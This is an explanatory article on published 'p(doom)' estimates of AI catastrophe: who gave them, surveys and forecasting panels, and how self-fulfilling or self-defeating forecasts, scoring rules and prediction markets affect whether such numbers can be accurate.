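# Public forecasts of AI catastrophe and how they change behaviour

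## What the published probabilities say and where they come from

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An example of the second is a future in which people survive but no longer have any say over what happens to them. Researchers, company executives and survey panels publish estimates ranging from almost zero to almost 100%.

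A published p(doom) can affect the outcome it forecasts, unlike an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, because it reaches people whose choices help decide whether the catastrophe happens: AI developers, those who could restrict them, and the voters and investors who influence both. Hearing the number may make these people more careful, but it may also make them hurry or give up. People who work on AI risk disagree about which effect is larger.

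### From forum shorthand to front pages

L'Express, in *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, cites a 2023 New York Times article and credits a Boston programmer with first using the term p(doom) in 2009. It credits the term's later spread to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. The programmer, Tim Tyler, seems to have coined it as shorthand in a comment on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and AI. The term stayed mostly within that community until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and eminent computer scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn publicly about AI.

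Mass attention came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views, according to *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed it with his own estimate of over 10% for human extinction within a decade. By October, the economist and columnist Tim Harford was describing P(doom) as a "suddenly mainstream" term in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026).

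Most of the numbers were years old by then, but more people now knew about them and knew that others did too. Economists and philosophers call something common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose every guest at a dinner notices that the chicken is raw in the middle. Each keeps eating, because each may be the only one who has noticed. When one guest says so aloud, the guests learn nothing new about the chicken, but each now knows that the others know, and they stop eating. Coxon described something like the earlier silence at the AI companies. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times, quotes Coxon as saying that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and voice their fear in private. A viral post cannot create common knowledge in the strict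 sense, but it comes much closer than a private worry does.

### One label, many events

Two people who give the same p(doom) may have different events in mind. Isaac King's January 2024 essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some of them: AI kills everyone within five to ten years; AI kills everyone within 80 to 200 years; people die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches humans at most mental work); people die shortly after someone builds superintelligence, which far exceeds humans. Someone who doubts that today's language models can lead to AGI may give a tiny probability to extinction within ten years and a large one to extinction after superintelligence, without contradicting themselves.

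The kind of catastrophe a forecast refers to matters as much as the date. A commenter under King's essay imagined a conversation between two people who both think it very likely that humans will lose control of their future to AI without dying out. One reports a p(doom) of 90%, meaning loss of control. The other reports 5%, meaning extinction, and regards loss of control as an acceptable trade-off. They think they disagree about what will happen, when they actually disagree about whether that trade-off is acceptable, which they never discuss.

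Forecasts also lose detail as people repeat them. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gave Hubinger's time span as the next decade in the body, but the summary at the top gave it as "this decade", which ends several years sooner. L'Express later credited the 10% to Coxon.

### Degrees of belief, and the conditions attached to them

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires. Nobody can do that for extinction, so every p(doom) is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly one person believes something on a scale from 0 to 100%. King gives the example of a friend who says "60% I'll go to the party tonight" where most people would say "probably". The 60% isn't based on a record of identical evenings, but it still tells the host more than "probably" does. If the friend says 60% on many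 evenings and turns up on about six in ten of them, the host can start to rely on his numbers. Nobody can test a p(doom) against repeated outcomes in this way, and *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology, warns policymakers that the figures don't come from a validated model.

The distinction between conditional and unconditional forecasts also gets lost. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if somebody takes, or fails to take, a stated action. An unconditional forecast takes everything into account, including how likely that action is. For example, a passenger in a car approaching a sharp bend can truthfully say that the car will almost certainly leave the road if the driver does not brake. The passenger can also truthfully say that the car will almost certainly stay on the road, because drivers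 who see a bend usually brake.

With AI the two can lie far apart. Take invented numbers. A forecaster believes that unrestrained development would end in catastrophe with probability 60%, that restrained development would do so with probability 5%, and that governments and companies will show restraint with probability 80%. Her unconditional forecast is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%.

A colleague who thinks the technology much less dangerous but expects no restraint could also publish 16%. Readers can't tell from the figure alone that she fears the technology more than he does and has more hope that people will restrain it. A commenter on an article by the political writer Richard Hanania pointed out that some optimistic forecasts surely allow for the chance that governments will ban or curb the technology. Anyone who cites such a forecast as a reason to do nothing is removing one of the assumptions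 that made it low.

### What individuals have said

The figures newspapers repeat most often come from a few famous people. Axios lists Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and did early work on the methods behind modern AI, at 10–20% for human extinction; Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, at up to 20%; and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 25% for things going "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase doesn't specify an event, so it could cover disasters well short of extinction.

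Hinton's estimates show how much a single number can leave out. In June 2024 he said that his own impression of the danger was above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10–20% to account for other people's opinions. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times reported that he immediately added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

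Some estimates are higher. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% and gave no time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. His overall estimate would also depend on how likely he thinks regulation or a slowdown is.

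People who volunteer a number are also an unusual group. Irving repeated his estimate in a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave an estimate of at least 10%, which he considered absurdly high. SMARTmania reported in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that Palisade acknowledges it found its speakers through its own contacts, that people with something to say were most likely to agree to an interview, and that safety staff are over-represented. Surveys are needed to learn the views of the wider field.

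### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. According to its *FAQ*, its lead researcher has run the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the paper on the first round ranked 16th among the world's most discussed papers of 2017. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The question that outsiders quote asks for the probability, with no time limit, that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer in 2023 was 5% and the mean 16.2%. A version limited to the next hundred years drew the same median and a mean of 14.4%, so the missing date seems to have mattered less than one might expect.

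AI Impacts collected the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, the month Coxon resigned. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, says the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. A minority of very high answers pulled the mean well above the median. The answers were spread widely around that 10% median. According to Hanania, a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, half answered 10% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more, including some who answered 100%.

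AI Impacts sent researchers 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, a rate of about one in ten. It kept 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list. The answers also predate the AI developments of 2025 and 2026.

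The respondents' shared sense of danger did not lead them to agree on policy either. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. These results are compatible, because a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% when asked and still worry mostly about other things.

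The result can depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, with a question adapted from the AI Impacts one. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which makes it closer to a conditional forecast. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the same AI Impacts question. Since such models learn from text that people have written, the result probably reflects how widely the human figures have circulated more than it reflects the risk.

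### Forecasting panels

Panels ask fewer people to think for longer, and they define the event precisely. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in world population below 5,000.

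Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other participants would say, and earned a better score for predicting them well. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100 among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. For catastrophe, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 1% assuming AGI arrives by 2070, while the same people put it at 0.225% without that assumption.

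The organisers paid participants for persuading one another, hoping to bring the two groups together, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few changed their minds. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* draws the same conclusion about both sides. In spring 2023 researchers tried again with fewer forecasters, some concerned about AI and some sceptical, but their views barely converged after two months of discussion. However, when Hadshar's colleagues asked the original tournament's participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share.

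The institute's newest figures date from May and June 2026 and come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which periodically polls AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives them only as conditional on the speed of AI progress. If progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%. For a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median expert gave 62% by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%.

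These figures can be combined into an unconditional estimate. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in an earlier wave the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in that middle case is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is between 4% and 8%. This estimate is only rough, because it mixes averages with medians and a critic has disputed whether the 23% is a probability at all.

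| Who | Figure | Event, time span and condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction; no date | Axios |
| Musk | up to 20% | Event and date unspecified | Axios |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly"; no date | Axios |
| Hubinger | over 10% | Human extinction within ten years | Axios |
| Irving | about 50% | Human extinction; no date | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
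| Williams | 70% | Human extinction within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | median 10%, mean 18.3% | Extinction or similar disempowerment; no date | Portfolio |
| Tournament, 2022: AI experts | median 3% | Population below 5,000 by 2100 | Hadshar |
| Tournament, 2022: superforecasters | median 0.38% | Population below 5,000 by 2100 | Hadshar |
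| Tournament, 2022: AI experts | median 12% | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | Hadshar |
| Tournament, 2022: superforecasters | median 2.13% | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | Hadshar |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | median 2% or 10% | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100, if progress to 2030 is slow or rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |

Few of these rows can be compared directly. The 2022 and 2026 expert panels are the most comparable because they used the same definition of catastrophe. The 2026 figure is lower even assuming rapid progress (10% against 12%), although AI advanced enormously between the two panels. The AI Impacts median rose over a shorter period. The panels had different members, and the 2022 figure rests on only 30 experts, so it would be rash to infer a trend from either change.

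The written reasons that LEAP's forecasters gave may be more useful than their median forecasts. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some thought it would not, because smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into passing protective rules. Their probabilities are therefore low partly because they expect others to take the danger seriously. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

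## How a published forecast can change its own outcome

Forecasters who expect frightened governments to pass protective rules may help cause that reaction by publishing their forecasts. A published forecast can change the risk when people who hear it revise their beliefs and some of them act differently. Suppose a minister who has never thought much about AI reads that a respected researcher puts p(doom) at 20%. She raises her own estimate from about 1% to 5% and funds inspectors at the AI companies. The inspectors then stop the release of a system that would have caused a catastrophe.

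This process can fail at any step. The minister may distrust the researcher, she may believe him but have no money for inspectors, or the inspectors may miss the dangerous system. The forecast can also raise the risk. If the minister concludes that a hostile country is about to build such a system, she may pay her own country's companies to build one first.

Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, a RAND Corporation paper, similarly divided the problem into how a prediction affects people's thinking, how their thinking and goals affect their actions, and how their actions affect events. He noted that the most important cases are the hardest to study, because nobody can rerun a national economy under controlled conditions. A review of the research available at the time had found no evidence that election polls had a large net effect on results, though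 it couldn't rule out small effects.

People also react to the reactions they expect from others. Rochberg imagines a president who announces that the stock market will fall sharply. Some investors sell because they believe him. Others sell because they expect the believers to push prices down, and still others because they expect many investors to reason this way.

### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

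The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which illustrates it with a story about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank can't pay its depositors. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so when enough depositors believe the rumour and try to withdraw their savings, the bank fails. Merton also gave the example of two governments that think war between them is inevitable. Each stockpiles weapons in self-defence and sees the other's stockpile as a threat, so the expectation of war helps to cause it. People who fear that high p(doom) figures encourage racing have a similar process in mind.

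Merton used "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for predictions that were false at the start. A broader usage covers any forecast whose publication makes the predicted event more likely, and it suits p(doom) better because nobody knows which of the published figures are false. In a footnote, Merton also mentioned the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true. Most writers now call this a self-defeating forecast.

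Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts both make it hard to judge the forecaster afterwards. Merton observed that someone who makes a self-fulfilling prophecy will cite what happened as proof that he was right from the beginning. Someone whose warning defeats itself looks foolish. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that seems wrong in hindsight, largely because it led to drastic public health measures. If humanity is still flourishing in 2100, people won't be able to tell from that alone whether today's warnings were false alarms or helped prevent a catastrophe.

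Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends partly on how people respond to one another. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes "hermits" from "trackers". A hermit does the opposite of what he expects most others to do. If he hears that a road will be jammed, he takes another, and if enough drivers are hermits, the jam never forms. A tracker does what she expects others to do. If she hears that other depositors are about to withdraw their money, she withdraws hers. In Palacio-Vera's model, a group with many hermits tends to defeat the forecasts it hears, and a group made up almost entirely of trackers tends to fulfil them.

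The people who hear a p(doom) probably include both hermits, who do what they think too few others are doing, and trackers, who do what they expect others to do. A researcher who moves into safety work because he thinks too few people do it is acting as a hermit, and a company that will slow down only if its rivals do is acting as a tracker. The same high p(doom) could lead the researcher to move into safety work and the company to conclude that its rivals don't intend to slow down.

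### Whether a public forecast can be accurate

If people react to a forecast, the forecaster has to allow for their reaction. Suppose she expects a 60% risk but realises that publishing 60% would alarm people enough to cut the risk to 20%. If she publishes 20% instead, people relax and the risk climbs to 50%. Each correction changes the risk again, so she has to make another. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible for this reason.

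In separate papers from 1954, Herbert Simon wrote about the effect of polls on elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about the effect of price forecasts on prices. To solve the problem of forecasts changing their own outcomes, they looked for a forecast that would be correct once people had reacted to it. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

A graph can plot the published probability along the bottom and the resulting risk up the side, both from 0 to 100%. A diagonal line marks the points where the two are equal, and a curve shows the resulting risk for each probability the forecaster might publish. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because no risk is lower than 0%, and ends on or below it, because no risk is higher than 100%. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point is accurate.

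In a passage that Rochberg reproduces, Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that a correct public prediction is possible in principle whenever a correct private one is. They added that their argument doesn't show that anyone can make a correct private prediction.

An accurate public forecast may not exist if a small change in the forecast can make the probability of the outcome jump. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases exceeds 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50% therefore leads to few cases, a forecast of 50% or below leads to many, and no forecast is right. Governments that ignore AI risk until its forecast probability passes some threshold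 could create the same problem. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

Even when an accurate forecast exists, it may be hard to find. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster would need to know exactly how people will react, including how far they will believe her, and that she may never learn this. Perdomo proves that an algorithm doesn't need this knowledge if it can publish forecasts, observe the outcomes and adjust, and that its error shrinks as the outcomes accumulate. This could work for a hospital that predicts heart disease in thousands of patients, but not for a forecaster of human extinction, who can't observe an extinction and then adjust her next forecast.

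### A toy model

An invented formula helps to show what follows from all this. Let p be the published probability of catastrophe and f(p) the actual risk once people have reacted to it:

f(p) = 1 − 2.5p(1 − p).

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Under this formula, people do the most to prevent a catastrophe when they think it is as likely as not, and nothing when they think it is impossible or certain. The formula is only an illustration, and neither its shape nor the 2.5 is an estimate of how real people behave.

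| Published forecast | Risk after people react | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | No |
| 10% | 77.5% | No |
| 40% | 40% | Yes |
| 50% | 37.5% | No |
| 90% | 77.5% | No |
| 100% | 100% | Yes |

If the forecaster publishes a 10% risk of catastrophe, people are reassured, and if she publishes 90%, they give up. Either way, the risk ends up at 77.5%. Two forecasts are accurate. If she publishes 40%, people make just enough effort to bring the risk to 40%. If she publishes 100%, nobody makes any effort and the catastrophe is certain. These two forecasts are equally accurate, but publishing 40% leaves humanity with a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

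Publishing a forecast of 50% leads to the lowest possible risk, 37.5%, so a forecaster who cares about the outcome has a reason to publish a number she knows is 12.5 percentage points too high. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on such forecasts, also distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish to influence events, and notes that people often predict an illness in order to prevent it.

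The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that climate scientists feel this conflict. It claims that they make more conservative predictions in scientific papers than in popular media because they fear that a forecast that accounted for society's efforts would weaken those efforts. But exaggeration works only while people believe the number. Once they learn that a forecaster adds ten points for effect, they will subtract ten, and they may also stop trusting her other numbers.

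These results depend on the shape of the curve. If alarm always led to more precaution, the formula might be f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. The accurate forecast would then be 50%, but publishing 100% would cut the risk to 20%. If alarm always led to more racing, the formula might be f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p. The accurate forecast would then be 25%, but publishing 90% would raise the risk to 64% and publishing 0% would lower it to 10%. Much of the disagreement about whether to publish p(doom) is about which of these curves is closest to reality.

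The curve also determines whether a forecaster can reach an accurate number by repeatedly revising her forecast. In the original model, a forecaster who considers publishing 90% works out that the risk would be 77.5%. If she considers publishing 77.5% instead, she gets about 56%, then 39%, and eventually settles at 40%. If people react more strongly, so that the 2.5 in the formula becomes 3.5, the accurate forecast (other than 100%) is about 29%. But a forecaster who starts at 30% gets further from it with each revision, moving to 26.5%, then 32%, then 24%, then 36%.

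Machine-learning researchers ran into the same problem when models trained on past data made predictions that changed later data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences what it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank charges a customer a high interest rate because it thinks she may default, and the high rate makes her more likely to default. They show that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the reaction to each change is mild enough and some technical conditions hold, and that otherwise it may never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later research, counts predictions that make themselves wrong as performative too.

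### What a decision-maker needs to know

A forecaster can avoid chasing people's reactions by publishing a separate number for each thing they might do. Suppose governments are considering a treaty to restrain AI development. She thinks the risk of catastrophe is 5% with the treaty and 40% without it, and she gives the treaty a 60% chance. Her unconditional forecast is

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 19%.

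A colleague thinks the risk is 19% with or without the treaty. Both forecasters publish 19%. A government that agrees with her that the treaty would cut the risk by 35 percentage points should be willing to give up a great deal for it, while one that agrees with him shouldn't give up anything. This is one reason some people, including Yudkowsky, ask for estimates that depend on what people do.

Suppose an opponent of the treaty argues that 19% is too low to justify it, and the governments agree and drop it. The forecaster's 19% was low only because she expected the governments to sign, so if her estimates were right, the risk is now 40%. Similarly, a 90% forecast from someone who expects no treaty doesn't show that a treaty would fail.

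The LEAP panel probably assumed some government restrictions too when it gave its low figures, which are conditional only on the speed of AI progress. A government that wants to know what its own rules would achieve needs forecasts conditional on those rules.

Conditional forecasts also solve the problem in the Covid-19 example. Boeken and colleagues point out that the pair of forecasts "many cases without distancing, few cases with it" stays correct whichever policy the government chooses after hearing it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly projects future temperatures for several pollution scenarios.

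This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action it is conditional on. If the published treaty figures also frightened companies into testing their systems more carefully, the risk without a treaty would fall below 40%. Boeken and colleagues also warn about conditions that share a cause with the outcome. Perhaps governments sign AI treaties only when they are on good terms, and good relations make the world safer with or without a treaty. The forecaster's 5% and 40% could then both be correct even if the treaty achieved nothing. The governments would need to know how much safer signing would make them, and they couldn't learn that from her figures.

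### How rewards for accuracy can backfire

Forecasting tournaments use scoring rules to reward accuracy. A common one, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens (0.3 squared) and 0.49 if it doesn't (0.7 squared). Under this rule, a forecaster gets the lowest penalty on average by publishing the probability she believes. Statisticians call rules with this property "proper", but the property holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the event.

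When a forecast affects the event, a proper scoring rule can reward the forecaster for making the event easier to predict. In the original toy model, the accurate forecast of 40% has an expected penalty of 0.24, while an inaccurate forecast of 90% has an expected penalty of only 0.19. A forecast of 100% has no penalty, because it makes the catastrophe certain, so a forecaster who cared only about her score would try to convince everyone that catastrophe was certain.

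*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for human experts and for AI systems built to make predictions. In one example, a newspaper forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, and its readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% have the same expected penalty of 0.09, while 60% has one of 0.24. The score therefore gives the newspaper no reason to choose 10% over 90%, even though the bank would probably survive the first forecast and fail after the second.

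A forecaster may even score better by publishing an inaccurate number when only one accurate number exists. In an invented example, the only accurate forecast is 30%, and the real risk rises or falls by one point for every four points she publishes above or below that. If she publishes 20%, the real risk is 27.5% and her expected penalty is 0.205, compared with 0.21 if she publishes 30%. Understating the risk makes the catastrophe slightly less likely and therefore slightly easier to predict, which lowers her penalty by more than her error raises it.

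A strictly proper scoring rule gives the best expected score only to the honest forecast, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when it does, every such rule in some cases gives the best expected score to an inaccurate forecast. Under fairly general assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never accurate unless it lies at an extreme. In their simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

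For events with only two outcomes, they also found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accuracy as one likes, but the organisers might have to pay millions of dollars for an accurate forecast near 67% and a few cents for one near 50%. With three or more outcomes, such as extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither, no proper rule can guarantee that closeness. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and built a simple class of rules that removes this incentive in a model with two outcomes and audits.

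Conditional forecasts create a different temptation, because only the forecast for the chosen policy can be checked. Suppose a government is choosing between a policy with an even chance of preventing a catastrophe and one that is sure to fail. An expert graded by Brier score expects a penalty of 0.25 if the government tries the promising policy and no penalty if it tries the hopeless one. He can gain by claiming that the promising policy would be even worse, because the government then won't try it and nobody will find out that he was wrong.

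Oesterheld and colleagues mention a remedy from earlier research: the decision-maker chooses partly at random, so that every policy has some chance of being tried. Governments are unlikely to leave a decision on an AI treaty partly to chance just to keep forecasters honest. Boeken and colleagues show that an expert's reward can instead depend on both accuracy and how well things turn out for the decision-maker. The expert then has no reason to steer the government towards a predictable failure.

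### Why nobody can collect on extinction

All of these rewards require someone to be alive to give them. If people can check a forecast of extinction only when humanity has survived, a forecaster gets the best score by publishing 0%, whatever she believes. The 2022 tournament avoided this by using reciprocal scoring, but that gave a participant who thought everyone else was wrong more reason to predict their mistaken forecasts than to be right about extinction.

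Prediction markets seem to offer another way to find out what people really believe. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. Oesterheld and colleagues find that in their model, prices are close to an accurate forecast when each trader has little influence, even if the price affects the event.

A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worthless even to someone who is sure that it will, because she won't be there to collect. The price of a contract that pays $1 if humanity survives is no more informative. Suppose a trader thinks survival has only a 50% chance and can buy the contract for 95 cents. If humanity survives, she gains five cents. If it doesn't, she loses 95 cents that she couldn't have spent anyway. She may as well buy, so the price stays close to $1 however worried traders are.

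Two people can avoid part of this problem if the sceptic pays first. He gives the worried person $100 now, and she promises to pay him $200 in ten years if they are both still alive. Ignoring interest and inflation, she expects to gain if she thinks the chance of extinction within those ten years is above 50%, and he expects to gain if he thinks it is below 50%. But the bet is effectively a loan, so its terms also depend on interest rates, how badly she needs the money now and whether he trusts her to repay it. If she already has savings she could spend before the catastrophe, another $100 may be worth little to her, and she may refuse the bet even though she believes extinction is likely.

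## The case for publishing: a warning can prevent what it predicts

A forecast of extinction may be worth publishing, even though nobody can be rewarded for getting it right, because the people who hear it may prevent the extinction. A town warned of floods builds dikes, and a government that expects a pandemic pays for vaccines. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that forecasts about dangerous new technologies can work the same way, by leading governments to regulate those technologies. The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming." In the same passage, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, he called it unjust to mock the alarmists later because things hadn't turned out so badly.

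Jonas was thinking mainly of ecological damage and biotechnology. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) explains that he distinguished fearing one's own violent death, which comes naturally, from fearing for people who aren't born yet, which takes effort. Jonas thought people had a duty to make that effort by imagining what could go wrong. He also held that when the stakes are enormous and knowledge is poor, gloomy forecasts deserve priority over hopeful ones. AI forecasters who talk about the next ten years have an easier task, because their listeners can fear for themselves.

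### Judging a warning that may have worked

If the town with the dike stays dry, anyone can still check the flood forecast by looking at how high the river rose. Astronomers' warnings are also easy to judge. In February 2025 the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth reached 3%, according to *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025). Astronomers later announced that it was no longer a threat, and nobody could credit the warning for that because nobody had changed the asteroid's path.

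AI has no measurement like a river's height to show whether the danger was real. AI forecasters could end up in the same position as the programmers who warned that software that stored years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. Companies spent heavily on repairs and little went wrong, but that would be expected whether the repairs worked or the danger had been small, so a forecaster who was mistaken can still claim that her warning worked.

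Stefan Schubert, a writer on existential risk, thinks people often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a disaster, an error he calls "sleepwalk bias". If AI forecasters share this bias, their risk estimates are too high. Schubert adds that it would be dangerous to relax for this reason, since an optimistic forecast can also defeat itself. Online commenters on his idea pointed out that some disasters happened even though many people saw them coming, including the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries.

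### What a number adds

Someone can warn about AI without giving a probability, but listeners may then misjudge how worried she is. Richards Heuer, who wrote a 1999 book on the psychology of intelligence analysis, asked 23 NATO officers what they understood by expressions of likelihood, and their answers differed widely. A climate scientist and an AI researcher may both call the risk in their field "high", even though only the AI researcher means that everyone will probably die.

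An employee of Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from many people, defended stating forecasts as numbers on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, using the example of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021 Foreign Policy wrote that Moscow probably wouldn't attack. In late January President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and on 9 February Al Jazeera ran an article predicting that Russia wouldn't invade. Readers would have struggled to combine these into one view. Over the same period the Metaculus forecast of an invasion rose from 34% to 45% and then, on 11 February, to 70%. Russia invaded 13 days later. One success picked out afterwards is weak evidence of how accurate such forecasts usually are, but readers of the numbers could at least see that the danger was growing.

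Numbers can also help two people find out why they disagree. Here is an example adapted from the same defence, with new figures. A sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a pessimist puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if someone used AI to shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic would then go up to 2% and the pessimist only to 11%. She would move so little because she already gives such an attack an 80% chance, while he gives it 1%. If the attack never comes, she should lower her figure to 6%, because

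80% × 11% + 20% × 6% = 10%.

They now have a disagreement that events can settle while both are alive. Nobody can score a forecaster's p(doom), but people can score her forecasts of cyberattacks, new laws and AI abilities, and trust her less if she is often wrong. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute has been "underwhelmed" by typical experts and superforecasters on AI progress, which they often underestimate. That is a reason to be cautious about their low estimates of risk, although someone can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right about how dangerous it is.

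### The number as the start of a conversation

Defenders of p(doom) on LessWrong mostly value it for the conversation that follows. *In partial defence of p(doom)* suggests asking employees of leading AI companies for their number. An answer below 1% would lead to the basic arguments for taking the danger seriously, and an answer of 80% to a discussion of what a person in that job ought to do. The post's own figure is about 80%, and most of the remaining 20% comes from the chance that the US government will stop everyone from building superintelligence until they know how to do it safely. One follow-up question about that figure would therefore bring up the policy the post favours. The post concedes that people mean different things by p(doom) and copy one another's answers, and it doesn't treat the term itself as worth spreading.

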